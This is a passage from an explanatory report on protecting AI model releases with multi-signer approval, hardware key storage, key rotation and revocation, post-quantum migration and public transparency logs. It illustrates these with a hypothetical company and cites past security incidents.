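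An older approach hides the shares under large amounts of random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this increases signatures to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and standard software cannot read them. Another NIST method, SLH-DSA, builds signatures almost entirely from hashes. Hashing removes the simple relationship between a key and its shares, and Porechna found no complete purpose-built scheme that splits an SLH-DSA key without a trusted dealer.

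None of these has an official standard yet. Brandão and Peralta's call, published in January 2026, invites teams to submit threshold schemes for public analysis, which may inform later recommendations. By mid-October, NIST had received 60 previews, including Mithril, Quorus and TALUS for ML-DSA. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported that patents may apply. NIST planned to set deadlines for full submissions only after the last preview talks, on October 13.

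Calder can have a post-quantum quorum now by giving each signer an ordinary ML-DSA key and counting the valid signatures. The drawback is that the signatures are large. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives ML-DSA signatures as 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, so three of them take up 7 to 14 kilobytes. That is a burden for a blockchain that stores a signature with every payment, but it makes no difference for a 900-gigabyte model.

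### How much safer a quorum is

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of compromising any one signer's key, and that success with one key does not affect the chances with another. The probability of compromising at least k of n keys is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. With p = 5% and a 3-of-5 quorum, the sum has three terms, for exactly three, four and five stolen keys:

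10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The same formula gives the chance that enough signers are available when Calder needs them, with p set to 0.9 if each can respond 90% of the time. The 5% and 90% figures are illustrative.

| Quorum | Chance an attacker gets enough keys | Chance enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 81% |
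| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |

A 3-of-5 quorum is more secure and more reliable than a 2-of-2. An attacker needs one more key, and Calder can still release a model when two signers are asleep or on a plane, because it takes three people to block a release. A 2-of-2 is simple to explain, but either signer can stop every release by losing a key.

### When signers share a weakness

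These figures hold only if the keys are independent, which they rarely are inside one company. Suppose the same IT team manages all five signers' laptops, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker takes over the management system and, through it, every laptop. The chance of losing the quorum is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, almost ten times the figure in the table. Moving to 4-of-5 would lower it only to 1.0%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared system. After that move, Calder would gain more from giving two of the signers separately managed devices than from appointing more signers.

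A shared manager can be a weakness too. If three of the five signers report to the same executive, that executive may be able to get a release approved by pressing them, even though each holds a separate key. Vetting staff and rotating duties can make collusion harder, but including a signer whose job doesn't depend on the launch probably helps more. Holding another signer's backup key causes a similar problem. If the head of security also keeps the head of research's backup key, that person and one other signer can meet a 3-of-5 quorum.

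Signers may also use the same software to review a release. If all five see the hash and the evaluation report on one web page, whoever controls that page can show them a false version, and they could approve the wrong model even if they are careful. Thieves misled several signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a similar way in 2025.

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) addresses this kind of common failure in network equipment by requiring at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. The same reasoning supports giving signers different makes of hardware key and more than one way to check a hash. The standard also repeats a warning from NIST that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. For five signers, two kinds of device are probably enough.

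### The Update Framework

A single quorum for everything would also be a weakness, since an attacker who defeated it could approve any file, replace any key and bring back any old version. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine, 2010) describes The Update Framework (TUF), which is designed to limit the damage when attackers steal some of a project's keys. TUF gives different jobs to different keys and lets each job have its own quorum. It counts separate signatures and does not split keys.

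| TUF role | What its keys sign | What this could mean at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and quorums for every role | Three of five senior signers, who keep their keys offline |
| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Three of five release signers, who approve the manifest for C-4 |
| Snapshot | The current version of every signed list | An online key that fixes which weights go with which system prompt |
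| Timestamp | A frequently renewed pointer to the latest snapshot | An automated key that signs every few hours |

The two online keys are the easiest to steal, so TUF gives them the least power. A thief with the timestamp key could hide an update from Calder's servers for a while but could not approve new weights. Someone who stole enough targets keys could approve a malicious model, and the root signers would then have to replace those keys. Someone who stole enough root keys would control the whole system, so projects keep those keys offline and rarely use them.

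Targets signers can also delegate part of their authority. Calder could let any two members of a smaller safety team approve changes to the system prompt, while changes to the weights would still need approval from three of the five release signers. This would make weekly prompt edits manageable without weakening the rule for new models.

Every TUF list has an expiry date, after which clients stop trusting it. Without one, an attacker who controlled the network could keep sending a server old but validly signed lists, hiding the existence of a newer model. The timestamp may last only a day, so the server can soon detect a problem. Calder could also set a 90-day limit on the approval of C-4, which would make the signers review what people had learned about the model since its release. But if they missed the date, servers that restarted might fail to load the model. Calder would need to remind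 the signers well before then and decide in advance what its servers should do when an approval lapses.

Each list also carries a version number, and a client rejects any list numbered lower than the last one it accepted. This rollback protection may be the most valuable part of TUF for AI models. Suppose C-4 turns out to help people make weapons and Calder replaces it with a safer C-4.1. The signatures on C-4 remain valid, so if the gate checked only signatures, one engineer could put C-4 back into service. A server that had stored the newer version number would reject C-4, provided that nobody could reset that number.

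Sometimes a company needs to return to an earlier version quickly, for example because the new one is giving users harmful answers. Under TUF, Calder would publish a new list, with a higher version number, that approves the old weights. A quorum would have to sign the new list, possibly in the middle of the night. Calder could have the signers approve a fallback version in advance. It could also let any one person switch a model off, since doing so does not put unapproved weights into use.

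TUF is now widely used. Sigstore distributes its own trusted keys through TUF, with a root quorum of three out of five people. Anyone who checks a keyless model signature in the usual way therefore already depends on such a quorum. Uptane, a variant of TUF, protects software updates for cars. TUF was built for clients whose operators want genuine updates, but an insider who controls a server can try to switch the checks off.

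### What AI developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the clearest public account of a two-person rule at an AI company. Under this rule, which Anthropic calls two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The rule is meant to make it less likely that a thief who takes over one employee's account can reach the weights. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic counts two-party control among more than 100 security controls and says other security-conscious organizations already follow the practice.

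The rule covers access to weights but not their release, so an employee with approved access might still be able to deploy an untested version. Other measures in the Anthropic report come closer to release control. Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must maintain approval controls for deployments. Some changes to the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure need additional reviews, and developers must sign their changes. In May 2025 the company was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

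OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar rule that requires several people to approve access to the storage holding research model weights. Neither company's rule requires a server to check signatures from a quorum of named people before loading a model.

Requiring a second approver adds less protection when more people are eligible to approve. If any two of 20 employees could approve a request, and each account had the same 5% chance of compromise as before, an attacker would have a 26% chance of controlling at least two accounts, compared with 0.73% for a 2-of-3 quorum. A short list of approvers is safer, but it makes it harder to have approvers available at all hours.

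The SL5 Standard has a broader rule called dual authorization, which it takes from NIST's catalogue of security controls. Two authorized people must approve certain commands or actions before anyone can carry them out. The standard lets each organization choose those actions, with emphasis on operations that involve its most capable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The accompanying NIST guidance suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and considering the risks of a two-person rule when an emergency needs an immediate response.

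A company could meet this rule without a release gate. The draft does not specifically list model releases among the actions that need two people. It also accepts either cryptographic methods that divide a secret between people or an approval workflow in software. With a workflow, whoever administers the software may be able to approve a request alone. To use the rule for release control, Calder would have to add releases to its list of protected actions, along with any change to the signers' public keys or the size of the quorum. The servers would also have to check the signatures themselves.

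## Keeping, replacing and revoking signing keys

Each of Calder's five signers needs somewhere to keep a key. Over the years a signer will probably lose one, a thief may steal one, and mathematicians may find a way to forge the kind of signature Calder chose. In any of these cases the servers have to stop trusting the old keys, which is often harder than getting them to accept new ones.

### What an HSM prevents

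Anyone who can read an ordinary file can copy a signing key stored in it, and the owner may discover the theft only from the forgeries, as Microsoft did in 2023. A hardware security module (HSM) is built to prevent copying. It creates the key internally, takes in a hash and returns a signature. Many HSMs erase their keys if someone opens the case, and backups leave the device only in encrypted form.

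Keeping a signing key in hardware makes it expensive, but not impossible, to copy. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that extracting a key from a TPM, a small security chip found in most PCs, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. A good hardware security module (HSM) should be much harder to defeat.

But an HSM will sign any hash an authorized caller sends. The hashes of a tampered C-4 and the tested one are both 32 bytes long, and the device can't identify the tampered one. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates with keys the company kept in HSMs. The intruder had taken over servers that were allowed to use the keys, so there was no need to copy them.

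The HSM still limits the damage. Calder could stop the forgery by cutting off the intruder's access, and the device's records should show how many signatures it made. If a thief had a copy of the key, Calder would have to replace the public key on every server. Calder can also make misuse harder by keeping the HSM locked between signings and requiring several people to unlock it.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

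The best-documented ceremony of this kind protects the root key of the internet's domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs DNS answers, and software that checks the signatures comes with the root public key installed. Someone who misused the private key could help send users to false addresses.

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the private key in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. It normally holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites. Each site has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part. Each officer has a metal key that opens a deposit box inside a safe, and the box holds a smartcard or similar token that helps to unlock the HSM. The HSMs are in a second safe, and a different ICANN employee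 opens each safe.

A typical ceremony goes like this:

1. The officers take out their tokens, and everyone compares the serial numbers on the sealed bags with the record of the previous ceremony.
2. An administrator starts a laptop that has no network connection, and three officers unlock the HSM.
3. The administrator loads a request from Verisign, the company that maintains the root data. It contains the public keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter. Verisign's representative reads out the hash of the request, and the people in the room compare it with the one on the screen.
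4. The HSM signs the keys. Staff then lock the device, seal the tokens in new bags and return everything to the safes.

A witness records the time of each step on a printed script, and cameras stream the event. ICANN publishes the annotated script, footage and equipment logs, so an outsider can check years later whether the right people followed the procedure.

Physical security can also keep the owners out. The day before a ceremony in February 2020, staff in California found they couldn't open one of the safes. A locksmith drilled it open, and the ceremony went ahead a few days late. Internet users noticed nothing because the signatures were for the quarter starting in April.

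Two months later, the pandemic kept most officers from travelling. Several mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN and watched by video while staff used them. The HSM made nine months of signatures instead of three, so that the next ceremony could be held later. ICANN's staff were holding keys that were meant to be beyond their control. A company should plan for this kind of exception before an emergency.

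Replacing the root key itself takes years. ICANN first replaced it in October 2018, a year late, because data had suggested that some servers didn't yet have the new public key. For the second replacement, ICANN created the key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026. It had dropped an earlier candidate key after the maker of its HSMs decided to stop producing them. Servers that automatically update their trusted root key accept a new one once the old key has signed it and they have seen it for 30 days. This wait gives ICANN time to notice and respond if someone introduces a false key.

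### Root keys and everyday keys

A company that updates a model every week can't fly people to a vault to sign each update. The DNS root has the same problem, since Verisign publishes a new version of its data about twice a day. ICANN solves this by delegation, using the root key to sign only Verisign's keys, which in turn sign the data.

Calder could divide the work in the same way, using TUF's root and targets roles. The root signers would hold a ceremony twice a year, and the release signers could approve weekly updates from their desks, each with a key in a small hardware device. The release signers could still do the easier parts of the ceremony every week, such as reading the hash aloud on a call while someone notes the time.

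Sigstore's root ceremony is closer to what most companies could afford. Its five keyholders came from companies and universities and held their first ceremony on a live video stream in June 2021. Each signed with a USB hardware key and submitted the signature to a public code repository. They can repeat the ceremony every few months because they don't have to visit a vault. But each keyholder looks after a device alone, with no safe or witness to help establish what happens to it between ceremonies.

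Delegated keys are easier to steal because people use them often. If Calder's root key authorizes a release key for six months and someone steals the release key at a random moment, the thief has three months to use it on average. Calder could shorten this time without holding more ceremonies by having the root key sign thirteen authorizations at once, each valid for a different fortnight. Staff would send them to the servers one at a time and withhold the rest after a theft. The stolen key would then stop working within two weeks, if the thief couldn't get the unused authorizations. ICANN also prepares a quarter's worth of short-lived signatures in advance at its ceremonies.

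### Expiry and revocation

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, so that a thief can't use a copy indefinitely. An expiry date sets when servers should stop accepting a key, even if they never receive another message. Revocation means announcing before that date that a key or certificate is no longer trustworthy.

Expiry depends on reliable evidence of when a signature was made. This is especially true in keyless signing, where a certificate lasts about ten minutes but people check the signatures months later. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that let someone with one stolen login token keep making valid signatures after the certificate had expired. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November 2026, the day Chainguard reported it.

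Revoking a key also casts doubt on everything it has signed. Suppose three of Calder's signers approved C-4 in March, and in June one of them reports that her hardware key has been missing since May. Her March signature is genuine, but whoever has the key could make a new signature and date it March. Calder can tell the two apart only if it has evidence of when each was made that the key's holder couldn't forge. If Calder instead rejects every signature from that key, C-4 has two valid signatures left and won't load on any server that restarts. If all five signers approved important releases and only three signatures were required, Calder could lose two keys and still load the model.

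### When verifiers never hear the news

A revocation protects only the machines that receive it. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of Go, a programming language widely used for server software, released two updates that block eight certificate authority keys. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) describes the keys as compromised, but the maintainers cited only "specific security concerns around their operation". The keys belonged to intermediate authorities, which issue certificates on behalf of a root authority. Garrett explains that a thief with such a key can sign a certificate for any website.

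On Linux, Go's standard certificate check doesn't look up revocation notices, so the maintainers put the list of blocked keys into Go itself. Go builds its libraries into each program, so to block the keys, a developer has to rebuild the program with the new version of Go, and users then have to install the rebuilt program. Software that nobody maintains will probably accept the eight keys until their certificates expire.

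People who download C-4 and check its signature offline have the same problem. Calder can do better on its own servers by making them fetch a fresh list of valid keys every day, much as TUF clients do. It still has to decide what a server should do when the list doesn't arrive. If the server keeps using the old list, an intruder who can block network traffic can keep a revoked key in use. If it shuts down, a fault in the distribution system could take every model offline. A reasonable compromise is for the server to keep running models that have already passed the signature check but refuse to load new ones.

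### Stealing the right to sign

Attackers can also obtain a working certificate without stealing an existing key. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a criminal group sent DigiCert, a large certificate authority, a support request with malware disguised as a screenshot. An employee opened the file, and the group stole activation codes meant for customers who were renewing certificates for signing software. It used the codes to get certificates and signed its own malware with them, so that Windows would show fewer warnings. Researchers have counted at least 75 certificates that the group has used since 2024, but they probably didn't all come from DigiCert, because the count starts about two years before the break-in.

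The group didn't need DigiCert's own signing keys, so storing those keys in an HSM would not have prevented the theft. Calder has a similar weakness if its help desk can register a new hardware key for a signer who reports losing the old one. A caller who fooled the help desk could then sign as one of the five signers. Replacing a signer's key should therefore require approval from several root signers, even though that makes a lost key harder to replace.

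### How AI is testing old and new algorithms

An HSM can't protect a private key that an attacker can calculate from the public one. For RSA, that means factoring a large number into two primes. Researchers measure progress in factoring with published challenge numbers. Three of these, 862, 895 and 896 bits long, were factored in 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site that credits faster engineering rather than new mathematics. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to coordinate the computing for at least one of them, a 270-digit number.

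*New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits of security and a 2,048-bit key, a size in normal use, at 107. Each extra bit of security doubles the work of breaking a key, so the larger key would take about 2³³, or nine billion, times as much effort. That estimate assumes nobody finds a better method.

A better attack on a signature scheme can appear late in the scheme's review. Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's selection of US standards for quantum-resistant signatures when *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) described an attack that recovered a private key at Rainbow's lowest security level in about 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. NIST left Rainbow out of the methods it selected that July. A company that had built Rainbow into its servers before NIST made its selection would have had to replace it quickly.

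The standardized alternatives, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are safer. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on such problems with outside experts. Their report, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the attack is far slower than known attacks against ML-DSA as standardized. Against the smallest version, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group still expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest security level an application can support and making algorithms easy to replace.

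SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, so better attacks on lattice-based cryptography wouldn't threaten it. Its signatures are slower to make and take up about 8 to 50 kilobytes, but this hardly matters for a root key that signs twice a year. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also approves two older hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing software. Each signature made with these methods uses up a one-time key, and reusing a key can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring an HSM from an old backup could cause such reuse, so SLH-DSA is probably safer for a company without specialist staff.

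### The warnings of December 2026

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, which many systems use, including the internet's root key. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity office said it was examining the claim. On 2 December, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, but it says that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

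On 2 December, the NSA published guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some used to sign software (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Elliptic curves are a newer basis for signatures than RSA and allow shorter keys. The NSA's list includes the two most common 256-bit types, P-256 and Ed25519, but not RSA.

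A way to calculate private keys from P-256 or Ed25519 public keys would matter a great deal for model signing, because Sigstore's software uses P-256 keys by default and FROST can produce Ed25519 signatures. Keyless signing discards the private key after ten minutes, but this helps only if nobody can calculate it again from the public key, which remains in the log.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance already recommended larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The browser makers' response is stronger evidence. Garrett notes that Google's Chrome will stop trusting intermediate authorities that use P-256 but will keep trusting those using RSA-2048. By the usual estimates P-256 is stronger, so Google probably has a reason to think otherwise. Chrome's timetable gave certificate authorities about a week to switch.

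As of 6 December, there was no public evidence that anyone had broken RSA-2048. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. That is a reasonable inference, but it relies on what the NSA left out. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called the discovery new and valid without saying which algorithms it affects.

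| Signature method | Position in early December 2026 | What Calder might do |
|---|---|---|
| P-256, Ed25519 | On the NSA's list of methods to look for; no public attack | Replace first |
| RSA-2048 | No public break; the NSA tolerates it where old systems need it | Replace soon |
| RSA-3072, P-384 | The NSA accepts them for root keys as a stopgap | Use only where nothing newer works |
| ML-DSA | Standardized; no practical attack known | Use for release keys, at the highest level |
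| SLH-DSA | Standardized; relies only on hashes | Consider for the root key |

### Moving a release key to a new algorithm

Changing algorithm is harder than rotating a key because the signing devices and the software that checks signatures may both need replacing. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Calder's migration might go as follows:

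1. Staff list every machine that holds one of Calder's public keys and the algorithm it uses.
2. The signers create new keys in devices that support the new algorithm.
3. The root signers use the old root key to sign the new root public key, and staff install it on every server.
4. The release signers sign each new model with both their old and new keys, and add new signatures to models already in use, including any approved fallback.
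5. Staff remove the old public keys from every server.

Calder can use the old root key to authenticate the new one only while nobody can forge the old key's signatures. If Calder waits too long, servers won't be able to distinguish a forged announcement from a real one, and staff will have to install the new key through some other trusted route. This is a good reason to install a spare root public key, based on different mathematics, long before anyone needs it.

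While old and new signatures are both in use, a server that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker method. A server that requires both stays secure unless both methods fail, and CIRG encourages hybrids of this kind. Older servers, however, may be able to check only the old signature. Valsorda stresses that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor remains, so Calder would get little protection from its new keys until it had removed the last old key.

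*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) includes code signing among the uses that need to migrate. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 presidential order requires post-quantum signatures on the US government's most important systems by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. They haven't said whether those critical systems include the keys that sign their models.

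A forged signature is useless once servers stop accepting its algorithm, whereas an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method of breaking the encryption appears. But old signatures still matter as evidence of past approvals. A 2026 signature will prove little to an investigator trying to establish in 2035 who approved C-4 if anyone could have forged it in the meantime. To preserve the evidence, Calder would need an independent party to timestamp the approval records with a newer algorithm before the old one fails.

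## Public logs of signed releases

Approval records help an investigator only if none are missing. After the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority, nobody could be sure what the intruder had signed. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the attack, explains that DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that issued its certificates. The intruder had taken over all eight servers and deleted or altered records on them. Suspicious entries still gave some hints, but finding none proved nothing. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and found serial numbers suggesting that there were more.

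The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, until someone posted the certificate's contents online on 28 August. DigiNotar went bankrupt after the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticizes the company for not reporting the attack at once.

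Google had never ordered a certificate from DigiNotar, so it would have known this one was false, but it had no way to see the certificate. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed public logs to fix this. Certificate authorities submit the website certificates they issue, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to add each one within a fixed time. Browsers reject certificates without this promise. Anyone can read the log, so website owners can look for certificates they didn't order.

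Software makers have since adopted the same idea for their releases. Transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, calls this binary transparency and argues that signatures alone are not enough to justify trust.

### A log with eight entries

Suppose Calder keeps a log in which each entry is the hash of one signed release. The hashes here have at most two digits to keep the arithmetic short. Calder combines two neighbouring hashes by multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. The first two entries, 12 and 40, give 3 × 12 + 40 = 76. Combining the results in pairs until one number is left produces a Merkle tree.

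| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 40, 75, 9, 61, 52, 58, 45 |
| Pairs | 76, 34, 35, 19 |
| Fours | 62, 24 |
| Tree head | 10 |

The operator signs and publishes the tree head, which depends on every entry below it. Real logs use SHA-256, so nobody can feasibly find a different set of entries with the same tree head.

C-4 is the sixth entry, with the hash 52. A server that has only the tree head can check that C-4 is in the log if the operator sends it the hashes 61, 19 and 62.

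1. The server combines 61 and 52: 3 × 61 + 52 = 235, which gives 35.
2. It combines 35 and 19: 3 × 35 + 19 = 124, which gives 24.
3. It combines 62 and 24: 3 × 62 + 24 = 210, which gives 10, the tree head.

The three hashes are an inclusion proof. If someone had replaced C-4 with a file whose hash was 53, the same steps would give 13, and the server would reject the file. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

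A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose an auditor saved the tree head, 21, when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries and a tree head of 10, and the operator sends the auditor the hashes 62, 35 and 19. The auditor combines 62 and 35 to get 21, the old tree head. The auditor then combines 35 and 19 to get 24, and 62 and 24 to get 10, the new tree head. Both results use the same 62 and 35, so the first six entries haven't changed.

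This works only if somebody has kept the old tree head. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that an operator could otherwise alter an old entry and recalculate the whole tree without anyone being able to tell.

### When a log has two versions

An operator could also keep two trees, which is called a split view. The tree it shows to people who monitor the log might have a harmless update as its eighth entry, while the one it shows to Calder's servers has a tampered C-4. Each tree has a signed tree head and valid proofs, so nobody will notice unless people who have seen different tree heads compare them. A thief who stole the operator's key could do the same thing without the operator knowing.

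Laurie and colleagues expected people who use a log to exchange tree heads, a practice they call gossip, but left the method of exchange to a later document. Two conflicting tree heads signed by the same log would prove that the log had misbehaved. However, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can stop the victim from comparing tree heads. Checks made after the fact can also come too late, because malicious software may already have turned them off.

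Syta and colleagues propose that independent witnesses sign each statement before anyone relies on it. For a log, each witness stores the last tree head it signed, requests a consistency proof, and signs the new tree head if the proof is valid. A server accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it, and it can check the signatures without a network connection.

Suppose there are ten witnesses and Calder's servers require seven signatures. A split view needs seven for each version, or fourteen in all. If three witnesses are corrupt and sign both versions, they supply six signatures. The seven honest witnesses will each sign only one version, so the operator can get at most thirteen. A fourth corrupt witness would make the split view possible.

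CoSi, the system that Syta and colleagues built, merges the witnesses' signatures into one, typically smaller than 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Calder would need far fewer witnesses. Syta and colleagues say that collecting separate signatures is practical with tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred.

Witnesses can check that each version number has only one set of files, which would make it hard for Calder to give one customer a different C-4 under the same name. They usually can't tell whether a release is safe or whether the right people approved it.

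*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) gives witnesses more to do. In this design, a minimum number of developers must sign each software release. Witnesses check those signatures against a policy, and some also confirm that the build is reproducible. Users' computers accept only releases that have passed these checks and entered a public log. In tests on Debian packages with more than a hundred verifiers, each witness spent about five minutes per package, mostly on rebuilding it.

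Witnesses could confirm that three of Calder's five signers had approved C-4. They could also repeat steps that took less computation, such as compression, but none could repeat the months of training.

The signature on the tree head is another possible weak point. The 2013 specification for certificate logs allows only P-256 and RSA signatures, and P-256 is one of the methods the NSA told operators to look for in December 2026. Anyone who could calculate a log's private key could sign a false tree head. The tree relies only on hashes, so witnesses who had saved earlier tree heads and signed with a safer method could still expose a false one.

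### Who runs the witnesses

Several groups now operate witnesses, which confirm only that a log's operator hasn't changed or removed old entries. Many of these services are still being tested. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains the policies used in Sigsum, a logging system for signed data. Everyone who checks a proof has a policy that lists the logs and witnesses they trust and the number of witness signatures they require.

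Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness as the first sustainable network able to serve many logs, whatever they contain. TrustFabric, a team at Google, runs the whole network, so even many devices offer little protection if that team makes a mistake or comes under pressure. The article calls for more independent operators. Transparency.dev says TrustFabric also runs test witnesses in the cloud and is still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another test service, whose operator warns that users have a decent chance of encountering bugs.

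If Calder's servers required seven witness signatures and four of ten witnesses went offline, no new release could load. Calder would probably have to require fewer signatures at first, or ask customers and universities to run witnesses under contract. The software is less of an obstacle. Valsorda needed fewer than 500 lines of code to add a log to a small service for looking up people's public keys.

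### Watching for a rogue insider

Rekor is Sigstore's public log of keyless signatures, and a developer can distribute proof that a signature is in the log with the model. The log can expose rogue insiders only to someone who monitors it, and it can't stop them, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do so.

Suppose an engineer takes control of Calder's automated signing account on a Saturday and signs an altered C-4. The signature is valid, and Rekor now contains an entry under Calder's name that nobody at Calder approved. A program that compares each new entry with Calder's list of approved releases could raise an alarm within minutes. Without such a program, the entry may go unnoticed for months. Laurie and colleagues write that certificate logs likewise do not detect false certificates, and depend on website owners to look for them.

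Outsiders can help less with monitoring model releases than certificates, because Calder's log entry shows them only a hash and a name, which don't reveal whether the release was approved. Calder has to do most of the monitoring itself, preferably through people who don't administer its logins. Alerts should also go to a board member or outside auditor, because a single executive could ignore them.

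An alarm may also come too late. Calder can switch off a hosted model within minutes but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. As a precaution, the release gate could refuse any model that has been in the log for less than a day, much as servers wait 30 days before trusting a new root key for the domain name system. Urgent fixes would need a faster route, which Calder would have to guard at least as carefully as the ordinary one.

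### Requiring proof of entry

An insider who can sign models might sign one without logging it. A server that checks the signature but doesn't require an inclusion proof will still load the model, and people monitoring the log won't see it.

The eight certificate authority keys that Go's maintainers blocked in October 2026 show how much this check matters. They belonged to the company eMudhra, and Mozilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026) records that a researcher reported them on 17 October. A private key of this type should be chosen at random from about 10¹¹⁵ possible numbers. Helme's *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (2026) reports that all eight were below 256 and one was 4, so anyone could have worked them out since April 2025.

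Chrome, Firefox and Safari all require evidence that a website's certificate is in a public log. No website certificates from these keys appeared in the logs, so Chrome would not have trusted a forged one by default. Most other software, including the standard tools in Python, Java and Go, doesn't check the logs. An attacker could have used a forged certificate against those programs without leaving any public trace.

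Six of the keys were for websites and two were for signing software. Certificate Transparency covers only website certificates, so the empty logs are no evidence of whether anyone misused the software-signing keys. Those two keys are the closer parallel to a key for signing models.

Website certificates may soon make the check harder to skip. The draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new kind of certificate with public logging built in. The design is partly a response to the large size of quantum-resistant signatures. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) reports that Google plans to have these certificates in production by roughly the end of 2027. Calder could get a similar effect by programming its servers to reject any signature without an inclusion proof. The servers wouldn't need to contact the log, because in Sigsum the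 signer obtains the proof and sends it with the data.

### Recording a model's whole history

A Rekor entry shows that someone signed C-4, but not how Calder made it or whether anyone tested it. Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system from Intel Labs, keeps a signed record of the inputs and outputs of each step from the training data to deployment, similar to CoSAI's signature chaining. The work at each step runs inside a protected part of a processor, which makes it harder for the machine's operator to tamper with it. Software signs each record with a key held in the protected part. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, so a checker can trace the finished model back to the training data. Atlas stores the records in an extended version of Rekor.

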